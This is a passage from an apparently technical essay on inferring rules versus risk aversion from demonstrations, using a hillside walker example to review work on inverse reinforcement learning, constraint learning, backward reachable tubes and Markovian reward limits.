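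Their dynamics are deterministic, so the demonstrator needs no margin and her path can touch the boundary. On slippery ground, the bend in her path would reflect the boundary plus any margin she keeps. A natural extension would be to request demonstrations with the same start and goal at two noise levels. If the bend moves closer to the ledge when the ground is dry, the difference was margin, and the detour that remains is better evidence of a rule.

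The learner can also choose the disturbances, at least when it causes them itself. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applies this to the risk envelopes of Singh and colleagues. A risk envelope is a set of probabilities, of which a cautious person considers the worst. Each demonstration cuts away part of the estimated envelope, but many cuts overlap with earlier ones. The learner therefore predicts the direction of the cut that each available disturbance would produce, and favours disturbances whose cuts would differ from those already made.

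In simulations with six randomly generated systems, the estimates converged faster and varied less between runs than with disturbances drawn from a fixed distribution. The demonstration with people is weaker evidence because the learner did not choose the disturbances while participants drove. They followed a car that kept its speed, accelerated or slowed down every four seconds, and Chen and colleagues checked afterwards whether the learner would have favoured the most informative manoeuvres. In the example they describe, it would have only slightly favoured the manoeuvre that turned out to be informative, giving it a probability of 0.42, compared with 0.38 and 0.20 for the other two.

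They did not run separate sessions with and without active choice because participants tended to change their driving style between sessions to "do better". This is a concern for all the tests in this section. A demonstrator who takes the detour on Monday and the strip on Tuesday may have noticed that the ground was drier or decided to be braver.

### Questions about risk

We can also ask the demonstrator to choose between gambles over money with stated odds. No rule about ledges applies to these gambles, so her choices should reflect only her attitude to risk. The learner can then check whether that attitude is enough to explain the detours.

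Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, give the learner a finite list of candidate attitudes and let it design the questions. They prove that for any two different candidates, some question makes them choose differently. The outcomes must have at least three different values, because with only two, everybody picks the option with the lower chance of the worse outcome, however cautious they are. Asking a walker to choose between two strips with the same prize and the same drop would therefore be useless. The original two-route choice avoids this because the sure 6 is a third value.

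For example, suppose someone has to choose between a 40 percent chance of losing 0.5 units and a 15 percent chance of losing 1 unit. A person who judges gambles by their average loss in the worst 20 percent of cases scores the first as a loss of 0.5 and the second as 0.75, and takes the first. A person who judges by the worst 50 percent scores them as 0.4 and 0.3, and takes the second.

To select a question, the learner calculates how much each candidate would lose, by its own standard, if it had to accept the other's choice. It picks the question with the largest product of the two losses, so that both candidates have strong, opposing preferences. For our exponential and CVaR walkers, if only the slip probability p can vary, the best question sets p to about 0.02. At that probability, the exponential walker values the strip at 6.8 and crosses, while the CVaR walker values it at 4 and goes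 round.

Cheng and colleagues simulated an agent whose attitude was one of 36 candidates. The candidates differed in how bad each outcome was, in the CVaR level, and in how much weight they gave to CVaR compared with the plain average. The learner needed up to 5,000 rounds of random questions to become certain of the right candidate, but was much faster with designed questions. They point out that experts can't be expected to answer hundreds of questions, and suggest having the learner make larger updates after each answer, at the risk of settling on the wrong candidate. They also prove that, when the size of each loss is known, a single question with enough options could separate all the candidates, though it might be long.

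Their simulated agent never made a mistake, but *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, July 2026) studies simulated agents that often do. The agent sees the possible losses of two investment portfolios, built from the price histories of 100 large American companies, and says which one it prefers. The learner considers 19 attitudes to risk, including several levels of CVaR and measures that depend only on spread or on a single high-loss percentile.

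The learner usually asks the question that best separates its two leading candidates, but one time in a hundred it picks the pair at random. After each answer, it multiplies the weight of every candidate that agrees by 0.55 and the weight of every candidate that disagrees by 0.45. The two factors are close together so that one careless answer has little effect.

The true attitude emerged after about 100 questions even when only 60 percent of the answers were consistent with it. A rough calculation shows why. If 60 of 100 answers favour the true candidate over a rival and 40 favour the rival, the true candidate has a net lead of 20 answers. Each of these multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.55/0.45, which together gives a factor of about 55. When 90 percent of answers are consistent, 25 questions have the same effect.

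Liu and colleagues also prove that the remaining uncertainty eventually shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. But with the experiment's settings, this guarantee would become useful only after more than a trillion questions, so the figure of 100 is based on the simulations.

When an agent's true attitude was missing from the list, the learner in both studies matched the agent to the nearest attitude on it. That is reasonable if the missing attitude is only a slightly different level of CVaR. But neither list contains a prohibition, and a learner that asked about the strip itself would presumably match a demonstrator under a prohibition to the most cautious candidate, with growing confidence. Anyone using these methods to detect rules should either add the prohibition as a candidate or keep the questions well away from the ledge.

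With the second approach, the answers about money give an independent estimate of caution, a. If that estimate is about 0.1, each detour at p = 0.01 favours a ban by 10.5 to 1, and the learner can no longer explain the detour by supposing that a is 0.2. This approach assumes that people are equally cautious about money and about ledges, but the questionnaires in Lazzati and Metelli's money game give us reason to doubt that.

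### Asking for the reason

The simplest test is to ask the demonstrator why she went round the back. "The path is closed" would suggest a prohibition, and "I didn't like the look of it" would suggest risk aversion. Either answer would save a great deal of computation. People can usually report an explicit rule, even when they could not describe their attitude to risk in numbers or specify the gap they need to merge onto a road.

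Her answer is not conclusive. People give tidy reasons for habits, and they may call something forbidden when they mean that it is foolish; "You can't walk there" could mean either. It helps to ask whether she would use the strip if it were perfectly dry and somebody were waiting at the other end with a large reward. This combines the noise test and the prize test in one question, and it avoids the trap at p = 0.1 because it removes the danger before it raises the prize. She may still not act as she says she would, so it is worth checking at least one answer against her behaviour.

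None of this works for old recordings, whose demonstrators may be impossible to find. If the demonstrator is a machine, an engineer may be able to check its program for the rule instead of inferring it.

### When the demonstrator is wrong about the noise

The tests so far assume that the demonstrator knows p. If she doesn't, her belief about p is another unknown, and it undermines some tests more than others.

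Mistaken beliefs about the slip probability weaken the noise test most, because the walker's switching point depends on the probability she believes in. Suppose the ground dries until p is 0.01, but the exponential walker still thinks it is 0.1. She takes the detour as reliably as before. Seeing that detour favours a ban by 10.5 to 1 over an exponential walker who knows the true p, but by only 1.001 to 1 over one with her mistaken belief. The detour therefore barely helps the learner separate the two explanations, and the learner may not detect the problem because its own figure for p is correct.

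The prize test can still work when the walker is wrong about the slip probability. A risk-neutral walker who always believes that p is 0.2 refuses a prize of 10 even on dry ground, but she accepts 12.5, so a larger prize distinguishes her from someone under a ban. If the exponential walker has the same false belief, she avoids the strip for every prize and at every real slip probability, exactly as she would under a ban. A false belief can also hide a limit. A walker with a limit of 0.05 who thinks that p is 0.04 will cross at a real p of 0.06, and the learner will conclude that she has no such limit.

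Experience may not correct these beliefs. Someone who never uses the strip because they think it is dangerous won't discover that it has become safe.

One remedy is to let the learner fit beliefs and preferences together, as Herman and colleagues did for beliefs and rewards. How well this can work depends on the form of the demonstrator's caution. For example, two payoff settings are enough to distinguish the exponential walker at p = 0.06 from a risk-neutral walker who believes that p is 0.38. Both will cross the ledge only for a prize of at least 22. If a net under the ledge makes a fall worth 0, the exponential walker will cross for 6.5, while the risk-neutral walker requires at least 9.7.

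Varying the payoffs does not separate the explanations under CVaR. The walker from earlier who knows that p is 0.01 and judges by the worst 10 percent of outcomes makes the same choices as the risk-neutral walker who thinks p is 0.1. This holds for any prize and any fall, as long as falling is the worse outcome.

A bet that pays out on a slip still distinguishes the pessimist from the CVaR walker. If a ticket pays 100 when a dummy slips on the same ground, the pessimist values it at 10 and the CVaR walker values it at 0.

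In Chen's car-following study, participants knew which manoeuvres the leading car might make but not how often, so the estimated envelope combines their guesses about frequency with their attitude to risk. One driver kept up speed for about four seconds while closing in on the leader. Chen and colleagues inferred that this driver thought the leader was unlikely to brake, and described the driver as risk-seeking. On this evidence, the driver could equally have had an ordinary attitude to risk and underestimated how often the leader would brake.

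A learner that actively chooses disturbances can make the mixing worse. Chen and colleagues assume that a person's view of the odds stays fixed, though they acknowledge that people adapt to what they see. If the learner makes the leading car brake more often to gain information, the driver may come to expect braking and leave a larger gap. The learner would then attribute the larger gap to caution rather than to the expectation it had created.

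Where possible, it is simpler to make sure the demonstrator knows the odds of slipping. The experimenter can state them, as studies that ask about gambles do, or let the demonstrator watch a hundred dummies cross. For the test at p = 0, a fence along the ledge is better than dry ground because she can see that she cannot fall. It also helps to ask her how likely she thinks a slip is. If she answers "about one in ten" when p is 0.01, her detour is not yet a reason to suspect that she is following a rule.

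## What goes wrong when the wrong explanation is reused

Many learners cannot run such tests. They have recordings from only one season or one machine, and their designer must choose an explanation before using the recordings. On the hillside, every serious explanation recommends the detour while p stays at 0.1 and the prize at 10, so the choice does no harm until conditions change.

In each row of the table, the demonstrator took the detour on every recorded trip. The trips were recorded at p = 0.1, except in the last row, where p was 0.2.

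| True reason for the detours | What the learner infers | What changes | What the learner does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | Ban on the strip | p falls to 0 | detour | earns 6 where 10 was safe |
| Ban on the strip | Risk aversion | p falls to 0 | strip | breaks the rule on every trip |
| Ban on the strip | Penalty of 5 for using it | prize rises to 20 | strip | breaks the rule on every trip |
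| Risk aversion | Penalty of 5 for using the strip | p falls to 0 | detour | earns 6 where 10 was safe |
| Limit of 0.05 on the chance of a fall | Risk aversion, with utility √(20 + total) | prize rises to 20 | strip | falls on one trip in ten, twice the limit |
| Low average return at p = 0.2 | Ban on the strip | p falls to 0.1 | detour | earns 6 where the average was 7 |

Obeying an imaginary ban reduces the payoff by at most 4 per trip here, which we can calculate in advance from the known payoffs. We can't calculate the harm of breaking a real rule this way, because the 10 and the −20 describe only what happens to the walker, and the reason for the rule may have nothing to do with her. The strip may be closed because birds nest there, or because loose rock falls from it onto a road.

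Breaking a rule can also make a learner appear to improve on its demonstrator. The learner that crosses a forbidden strip earns 10 where the demonstrator earned 6. In the tests of *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, the true constraint is known, so a return above that of the best safe policy implies a violation. Outside a benchmark, the best safe return is unknown, but a learner that suddenly does much better than its demonstrator is still worth checking.

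Copying the demonstrator's actions without explaining them does not avoid the problem. In the same tests, an imitation learner did exactly as well as the constraint learner while the environment stayed the same, but behaved unsafely once the environment changed.

### Rules stored as penalties

At p = 0.1 and a prize of 10, the penalty of 5 in the table lowers the value of the strip from 7 to 2, which is enough to keep the learner off it. But the learner crosses once the prize passes 14.4. A penalty of 100 would keep the learner off the strip only until the prize reached 120.

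If the demonstrator was only being cautious, the same penalty is too strong, because it keeps the learner off the strip even when it is dry. A penalty between 1 and 4 would explain her detours at p = 0.1, assuming she makes no mistakes, and would let the learner cross at p = 0. But it would also let the learner cross if the strip was forbidden. Whoever sets the penalty is therefore choosing between the explanations, perhaps without realising it.

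Sometimes no penalty works even in the original setting. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives a small mathematical example in which every penalty produces a solution that either breaks the constraint or is needlessly strict. We can build a similar example on the hillside by adding a middle path that is worth 6.2 on average and has a 0.04 chance of a fall. At p = 0.1, a walker with a limit of 0.05 per trip takes the middle path, because the strip is too risky and the detour is worth only 6.

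If a penalty for each fall replaces her limit, the strip has the highest value when the penalty is below 10, and the detour does when it is above 10. At exactly 10, the strip and the detour are both worth 6, and the middle path is worth 5.8. No penalty makes the middle path the best choice, so a learner that can fit only penalties cannot explain what she does.

Penalties remain attractive because they are easier to compute. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares learning a correction to the reward with learning a separate cost, and reports a trade-off between simplicity and how well the result generalises.

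At the other extreme, *ILCL* (2025) stores constraints as logical formulas about the order of events. Its learned formulas did not match the true ones exactly, but in new environments they led to violation rates of only 7.8 percent on average, with rewards similar to those under the true rules. The learner cannot trade a formula off against reward, so a larger reward never justifies breaking it. This protects a correctly inferred rule, but it would equally protect a habit misread as a rule.

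### What a reward cannot express

Adjusting the penalty fails partly because of the form of the reward. An ordinary reward is Markovian, which means that the reward at each step depends only on that step, and the return is the sum of these rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, work out which tasks such a reward can express. They count a task as expressible only if some Markovian reward ranks all policies in the same order as the task does. Matching only the best policy would be easy, but a learner rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too.

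They show that a single reward works for a task with several objectives only if the task amounts to a weighted sum of those objectives. Maximising return while keeping expected falls within a budget is not such a sum, except in trivial cases such as a budget that nobody could exceed.

The hillside example shows why. At p = 0.1, a walker with a budget of 0.05 falls per trip does best by using the strip on half her trips. Increasing that share helps up to half and hurts beyond it. Under a single reward, every extra trip along the strip changes her average by the same amount, so increasing the share always helps, always hurts, or makes no difference.

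A hard ban causes trouble once there is a third route, such as the muddy path worth 2. An agent with the ban prefers the mud to any plan that includes the strip, even once in a million trips. An agent with a penalty of any fixed size still prefers taking the detour to taking the mud, even if the plan includes the strip, as long as it uses the strip rarely enough.

For risk aversion, Skalse and Abate consider two rewards that put every conceivable trajectory in the same order. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, they prove that the returns G₁ and G₂ must satisfy

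G₁ = b × G₂ + a, with b above 0.

One return is therefore a straight-line function of the other. A risk-averse utility function is curved, so no Markovian reward can reproduce it. This applies to the exponential, logarithmic, power and quadratic utilities usually used to model risk aversion. Skalse and Abate's explanation is that a Markovian reward always has a best policy that ignores the past, whereas a risk-averse person's choice can depend on what she has already earned.

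An exception is a task that branches like a tree, where no state can arise in two different ways. We can then write the utility directly into the reward. A single crossing of the hillside is such a task. For the walker with utility √(20 + total), we replace the returns of 6, 10 and −20 with 5.10, 5.48 and 0. An ordinary learner then makes the same choice as the walker at every p.

The substitution stops working when this walker crosses several times a day, because at p = 0.1 she switches to the strip once she has earned 20. The learner still compares its stored rewards of 4.93 and 5.10 and takes the detour. Skalse and Abate warn more generally that building such a reward requires detailed knowledge of one environment, and that the reward no longer produces the same behaviour in another.

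They also introduce modal tasks, which depend on what could happen as well as on what does happen. For example, an agent told to always be able to return to the start can comply without ever going back. In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly for a modal task, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the task doesn't actually depend on what could happen.

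"Never stand where one slip would take you over the ledge" is a modal rule, meaning that it depends on what could happen. When the rock is wet, a penalty for using the strip beside the ledge expresses the rule well enough. Once somebody builds a fence along the ledge, the rule allows use of the strip, but the penalty still discourages it.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

A learner that fits a reward also needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the three most common models: perfect choice, noisy choice based on the value of each action, and the causal entropy model.

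Even a correct model can leave the learner unprepared for new conditions. Suppose a learner knows that the detour is worth 6 but not what the strip's outcomes are worth, and watches a risk-neutral demonstrator at p = 0.1. Her choices show at most that the strip is worth 7 on average. That average fits a safe crossing worth 10 and a fall worth −20, but also a safe crossing worth 5 and a fall worth 25. A learner that settled on the second pair would take the detour on dry ground and the strip at p = 0.5, because it would value a fall more than a safe crossing.

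Skalse and Abate measure how much two rewards differ on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that rewards which explain the same behaviour equally well can differ by the maximum of 1 if the transition probabilities change even slightly.

Very few errors in the model are harmless. With the causal model, the learner still ranks policies correctly if it misjudges how noisy the demonstrator is, but any other mistake can make the ranking wrong. If the learner uses the model of perfect choice, even misjudging the noise can lead to a wrong ranking. Skalse and Abate note that none of the three models includes risk aversion, and leave that extension to future work.

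At p = 0.1, the exponential walker with a = 0.1 values the strip at −0.7, although its average return is 7. A learner using the causal model mistakes −0.7 for the average return. It can explain the gap by concluding that a fall is worth −97 or by adding a penalty of 7.7 for using the strip. Only the first mistake has less effect as the ground dries. The trajectory model distorted the inference even more, because it treated sensible detours as evidence of a ban.

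An error in the transition probabilities can do as much damage. Skalse and Abate prove that a slight error can put the inferred reward at half the maximum distance from the true one, about as far apart as two unrelated rewards. A slightly wrong discount factor can do the same.

A tiny error in the learner's estimate of p, the probability of a fall, can matter. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 1,000 and a fall −8,930. Crossing the strip is then worth 7 on average if p is 0.1, but about −3 if p is 0.101. A learner that knows these payoffs and believes p is 0.1 expects a risk-neutral walker to cross. If p is actually 0.101 and the walker knows it, she takes the detour, and the learner starts to suspect a ban.

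These are worst-case results. Skalse and Abate do not estimate how often such errors occur, and they consider some of the cases behind their proofs unlikely, such as a demonstrator who hardly cares what she does. But they cite experiments in which a wrong model of the demonstrator led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model reduced them.

### The failure set and the tube around it

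Learned constraints have a similar weakness, even when the demonstrator is following a rule. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) ask which set of states a constraint learner actually recovers.

Their example is a driver crossing a forest without hitting a tree. The failure set contains the states in which the car has hit a tree. The backward reachable tube is larger, because it also contains the states from which the driver can no longer be sure of avoiding a collision. Suppose a car heads for a tree at 20 metres per second, with no room to swerve, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so at that speed every position within 40 metres of the tree is in the tube. If the car could brake twice as hard, the distance would be 20 metres.

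Safe demonstrations, however many there are, cannot distinguish the failure set from the tube. A driver who never hits a tree never enters the tube, because from there she would end up hitting one. Staying out of the tube is also enough to avoid hitting a tree, because the failure set lies inside it. The rules "don't hit trees" and "don't enter the tube" therefore permit the same behaviour and, under the same reward, have the same best policies.

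Qadri and colleagues then prove that an ideal learner recovers the tube. Their theorem assumes the following:

- The expert maximises reward plus causal entropy without breaking the constraint, and only one policy does this best.
- The learner knows the reward, begins with no constraint, and finds the best unconstrained policy exactly.
- The learner then finds the best possible classifier for telling its own states from the expert's, with no limit on the classifier's form.

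The best classifier gives each state the score

log(learner's visiting frequency / expert's visiting frequency).

The entropy term ensures that the unconstrained learner visits every state at least occasionally, and that the expert visits every state outside the tube. After a single round, the score is therefore infinite inside the tube, where the expert's frequency is zero, and finite everywhere else.

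Complete coverage is a lot to ask of a human expert. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the theorem to several tasks whose demonstrations together cover the space. Even then, if a cautious driver always stays at least 60 metres from trees at a speed where 40 would be enough, the learner has no reason to treat the extra 20 metres differently from the tube.

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, make the same point about an expert who leaves the expected route where it was already safe. The learner adds the avoided states to the constraint, making it a conservative estimate. A tube is still useful to Yang and Sibai because they train safety filters, which must step in before failure becomes unavoidable, and the tube marks the states where it is unavoidable. In four simulated systems,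 their filters did about as well as filters trained with the true safety labels.

### The agile car and the clumsy car

Qadri and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. An agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 either way, and a clumsy version by only 0.7. A disturbance of up to 0.6 could push either car along each axis.

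For each version, they trained experts that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They then ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task method on the demonstrations, and separately computed the true tubes on a grid of eight million points.

The learned constraints resembled the tubes. The agile car's constraint nearly matched the obstacle, while the clumsy car's was larger. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to states that the demonstrations did not cover. They also suggest that the effect is easy to miss because researchers commonly test constraint learning on agile systems, whose tubes are hardly larger than their failure sets.

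### An opponent instead of chance

The definition of the tube assumes the worst-case disturbance. A state is safe only if some way of steering keeps the car out of the failure set whatever the wind does within stated limits. Computing the tube means solving a game in which the driver steers away from the tree while the wind pushes the car towards it.

When chance is modeled as an opponent, only the possibility of a slip matters, not its probability. On the hillside, the strip therefore belongs to the tube whenever the slip probability p is above 0, whether it is 0.2 or 0.000001. Avoiding the tube is then the same as obeying a hard ban on any risk of falling.

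With random noise, a walker can enter the tube and come out unharmed. A walker whose risk limit is 0.05 enters whenever p is at most 0.05 and the strip gives more reward. Her recordings then include states inside the tube, so the proof no longer applies to her. What the learner recovers depends on how much risk she accepts, as it did with the margins on the windy hillside.

The worst-case view doesn't require an estimate of p. But the designer still has to choose the limits on the disturbance, and the guarantee no longer holds if a gust exceeds them.

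### Moving a constraint to another system

A tube depends on brakes, tyres and wind, so a learned constraint still reflects the demonstrator's dynamics when it is reused. Qadri and colleagues examine three kinds of transfer.

Nothing goes wrong if the demonstrations come from a very agile system and the new one is less agile. The learned constraint is then nearly identical to the failure set, and the new system computes its own tube as it plans.

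If the demonstrations come from a clumsy system, a more agile new system is too cautious. A car with better brakes keeps 40 metres away from the tree when it needs only 20. It may even have no permitted plan, for instance if it starts 30 metres away at full speed.

The remaining case reuses a constraint learned from a moderately agile system on a clumsy one. The learned constraint is already a tube, and the clumsy car has to avoid every state from which it might be forced into that tube. Qadri and colleagues conclude that the car will again be too cautious.

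That conclusion seems too pessimistic. By definition, a car outside its own tube can stay outside it indefinitely. Qadri and colleagues assume that the more agile car's tube lies entirely inside the clumsy car's. The clumsy car can therefore avoid both tubes by staying outside its own, and does not need to keep further away than usual.

The same is true of braking. The better car's tube is 20 metres deep at full speed and shrinks to nothing as the car slows down. A car with weak brakes has to start braking 40 metres from the tree to stay out of that tube, the same distance it needs to avoid the tree itself. If the learned constraint is exact, the loss arises only when the new system is more capable or the conditions are calmer, as when the ground on the hillside dries.

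Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set itself by learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. On the hillside, this amounts to the noise test.

The paper leaves this proposal to future work, and it has limits. The remaining states always include the whole tube of the most capable system in the data, so recordings from cars that need 40, 30 and 20 metres to stop still leave 20 metres of open ground inside the constraint. Errors also accumulate, because the combined map omits a dangerous state if any one of the maps misses it. If five maps each miss a random 2 percent of the tree, the combined map misses nearly 10 percent.

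They also suggest learning constraints from features that do not depend on the dynamics. In the forest, for example, the distance to the nearest tree would mean the same thing for every car.

### When all avoidance counts as danger

Qadri and colleagues at least assume the demonstrator is following a rule, whereas other researchers treat the distance people keep from something as a measure of how dangerous it is.

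Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, want a robot to take more care with a glass of water near a computer than with an empty cereal box. They recorded seven short videos of a person carrying objects around other objects on a table. From the distances in each frame, they trained a network to predict how close people come for a given pair of objects. A language model added general knowledge by rating about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). The two parts combine into a score called viability:

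viability = P(distance below d | safe, these objects) × P(safe | these objects).

Risk rises as viability falls. Suppose a person carrying a cup is within 30 centimetres of a laptop in 10 percent of the frames, and the language model's rating corresponds to a 0.4 chance that the pair is safe. Viability at 30 centimetres is then 0.04.

Bayes' rule would also divide by how often the objects come that close, safely or not. Chen and colleagues cannot measure this frequency without unsafe examples, so they assume it is the same for all objects. As a result, the model treats any unusually wide gap as a sign of danger. A museum visitor who carries a cup well clear of a statue because a posted rule requires it will keep the same distance as one who is afraid of staining the statue. Someone who just wants room to move might do the same.

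The robot's planner then finds the distance at which viability reaches 0.1 and treats everything closer as off limits. This turns the person's habit, which had already been reinterpreted as a level of risk, into a prohibition. The forbidden distance also partly reflects how steady that person's hand was, so a robot with a steadier grip would keep further away than it needs to, like the car with better brakes.

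Chen and colleagues noticed one source of excessive caution. If the language model gives a pair of objects no chance of being safe, viability is zero at every distance, whatever people do. They therefore let the language model's influence fade as the objects move apart. This does not correct for distances that people kept for reasons other than danger.

The evaluation could not have revealed that mistake either. In 16 robot experiments, 14 people ranked four trajectories from least to most risky in appearance. They put the risk-field trajectory first in 134 of 224 rankings and a human operator's first in 62, while the two learned policies were far behind. This is good evidence that the robot looked careful, but a robot that kept well away from harmless objects would also have scored highly.

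The language model might help here, because it gives a reason for each rating, such as spillage or electrocution. If people avoid an object and the model identifies no hazard, a rule or habit becomes a more plausible explanation. Chen and colleagues do not use the reasons this way.

### Acting while the explanations are tied

A designer often has to act before knowing which explanation is right. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and treat it as the true one. These methods also don't estimate how bad a wrong pick would be. On dry ground, a learner that had seen only detours at p = 0.1 would risk either wasting 4 per trip or breaking a rule.

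One alternative is to obey the strictest explanation. Chiu and colleagues did this by accepting a plan only if it was safe under every constraint that fitted the demonstrations. The learner never breaks a rule on its list, but if there was no ban, it loses 4 on every dry trip, or 1,000 over 250 such trips. This loss tends to grow with the number of explanations, because each may forbid something different. In a new place, together they may forbid every route.

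Lazzati and Metelli propose optimising for the worst case instead. For each choice, the learner works out the largest loss under any explanation that fits the demonstrations, then takes the choice for which this loss is smallest. This can be less cautious than obeying the strictest explanation. Suppose nothing is forbidden, p is 0.015, and the demonstrator either has the exponential utility with a = 0.1 or judges by the average of the worst 10 percent of cases (CVaR). The strip is worth 7.5 under the exponential utility and 5.5 under CVaR, while the detour is worth 6 under both. The detour could lose 1.5 and the strip at most 0.5, so the learner takes the strip.

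Prohibitions are hard to include in this calculation. To compare a broken rule with a loss of 4, the learner must assign the harm a number, which turns the rule back into a penalty. If the learner instead treats the harm as unlimited, a single improbable prohibition on the list is enough to keep it on the detour forever.

Probabilities would help the learner discount far-fetched bans. If a ban has a probability of 0.01 and breaking it would incur a loss of 100, the average loss is 1 for crossing dry ground and 3.96 for the detour. Lazzati and Metelli do not assume that the learner has such probabilities, and it is hard to say where they would come from on the hillside.

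The smallest achievable worst-case loss, which Lazzati and Metelli call the uninformativeness of the data, shows whether the data are good enough for the intended use. If the learner will work only at p = 0.1, the recorded detours have an uninformativeness of 0, because the same action is best under every explanation that fits. If it will work on dry ground and must not break a possible ban, the uninformativeness is 4 per trip. A user who can tolerate a loss of only 1 has to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

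Asking the demonstrator takes time and attention, but the learner has to do it only once. If a ban and ordinary caution are equally likely, always taking the detour on dry ground loses 2 per trip on average. If asking loses 5 and gets a reliable answer, it is worthwhile for three or more trips but not for a single crossing.

The learner can keep taking the detour while it waits for the answer, since an unnecessary detour carries a penalty of 4 and does no lasting harm. But a car that stops on a slip road to find out whether forty metres is a legal minimum is a hazard, so the carmaker has to ask before selling it.
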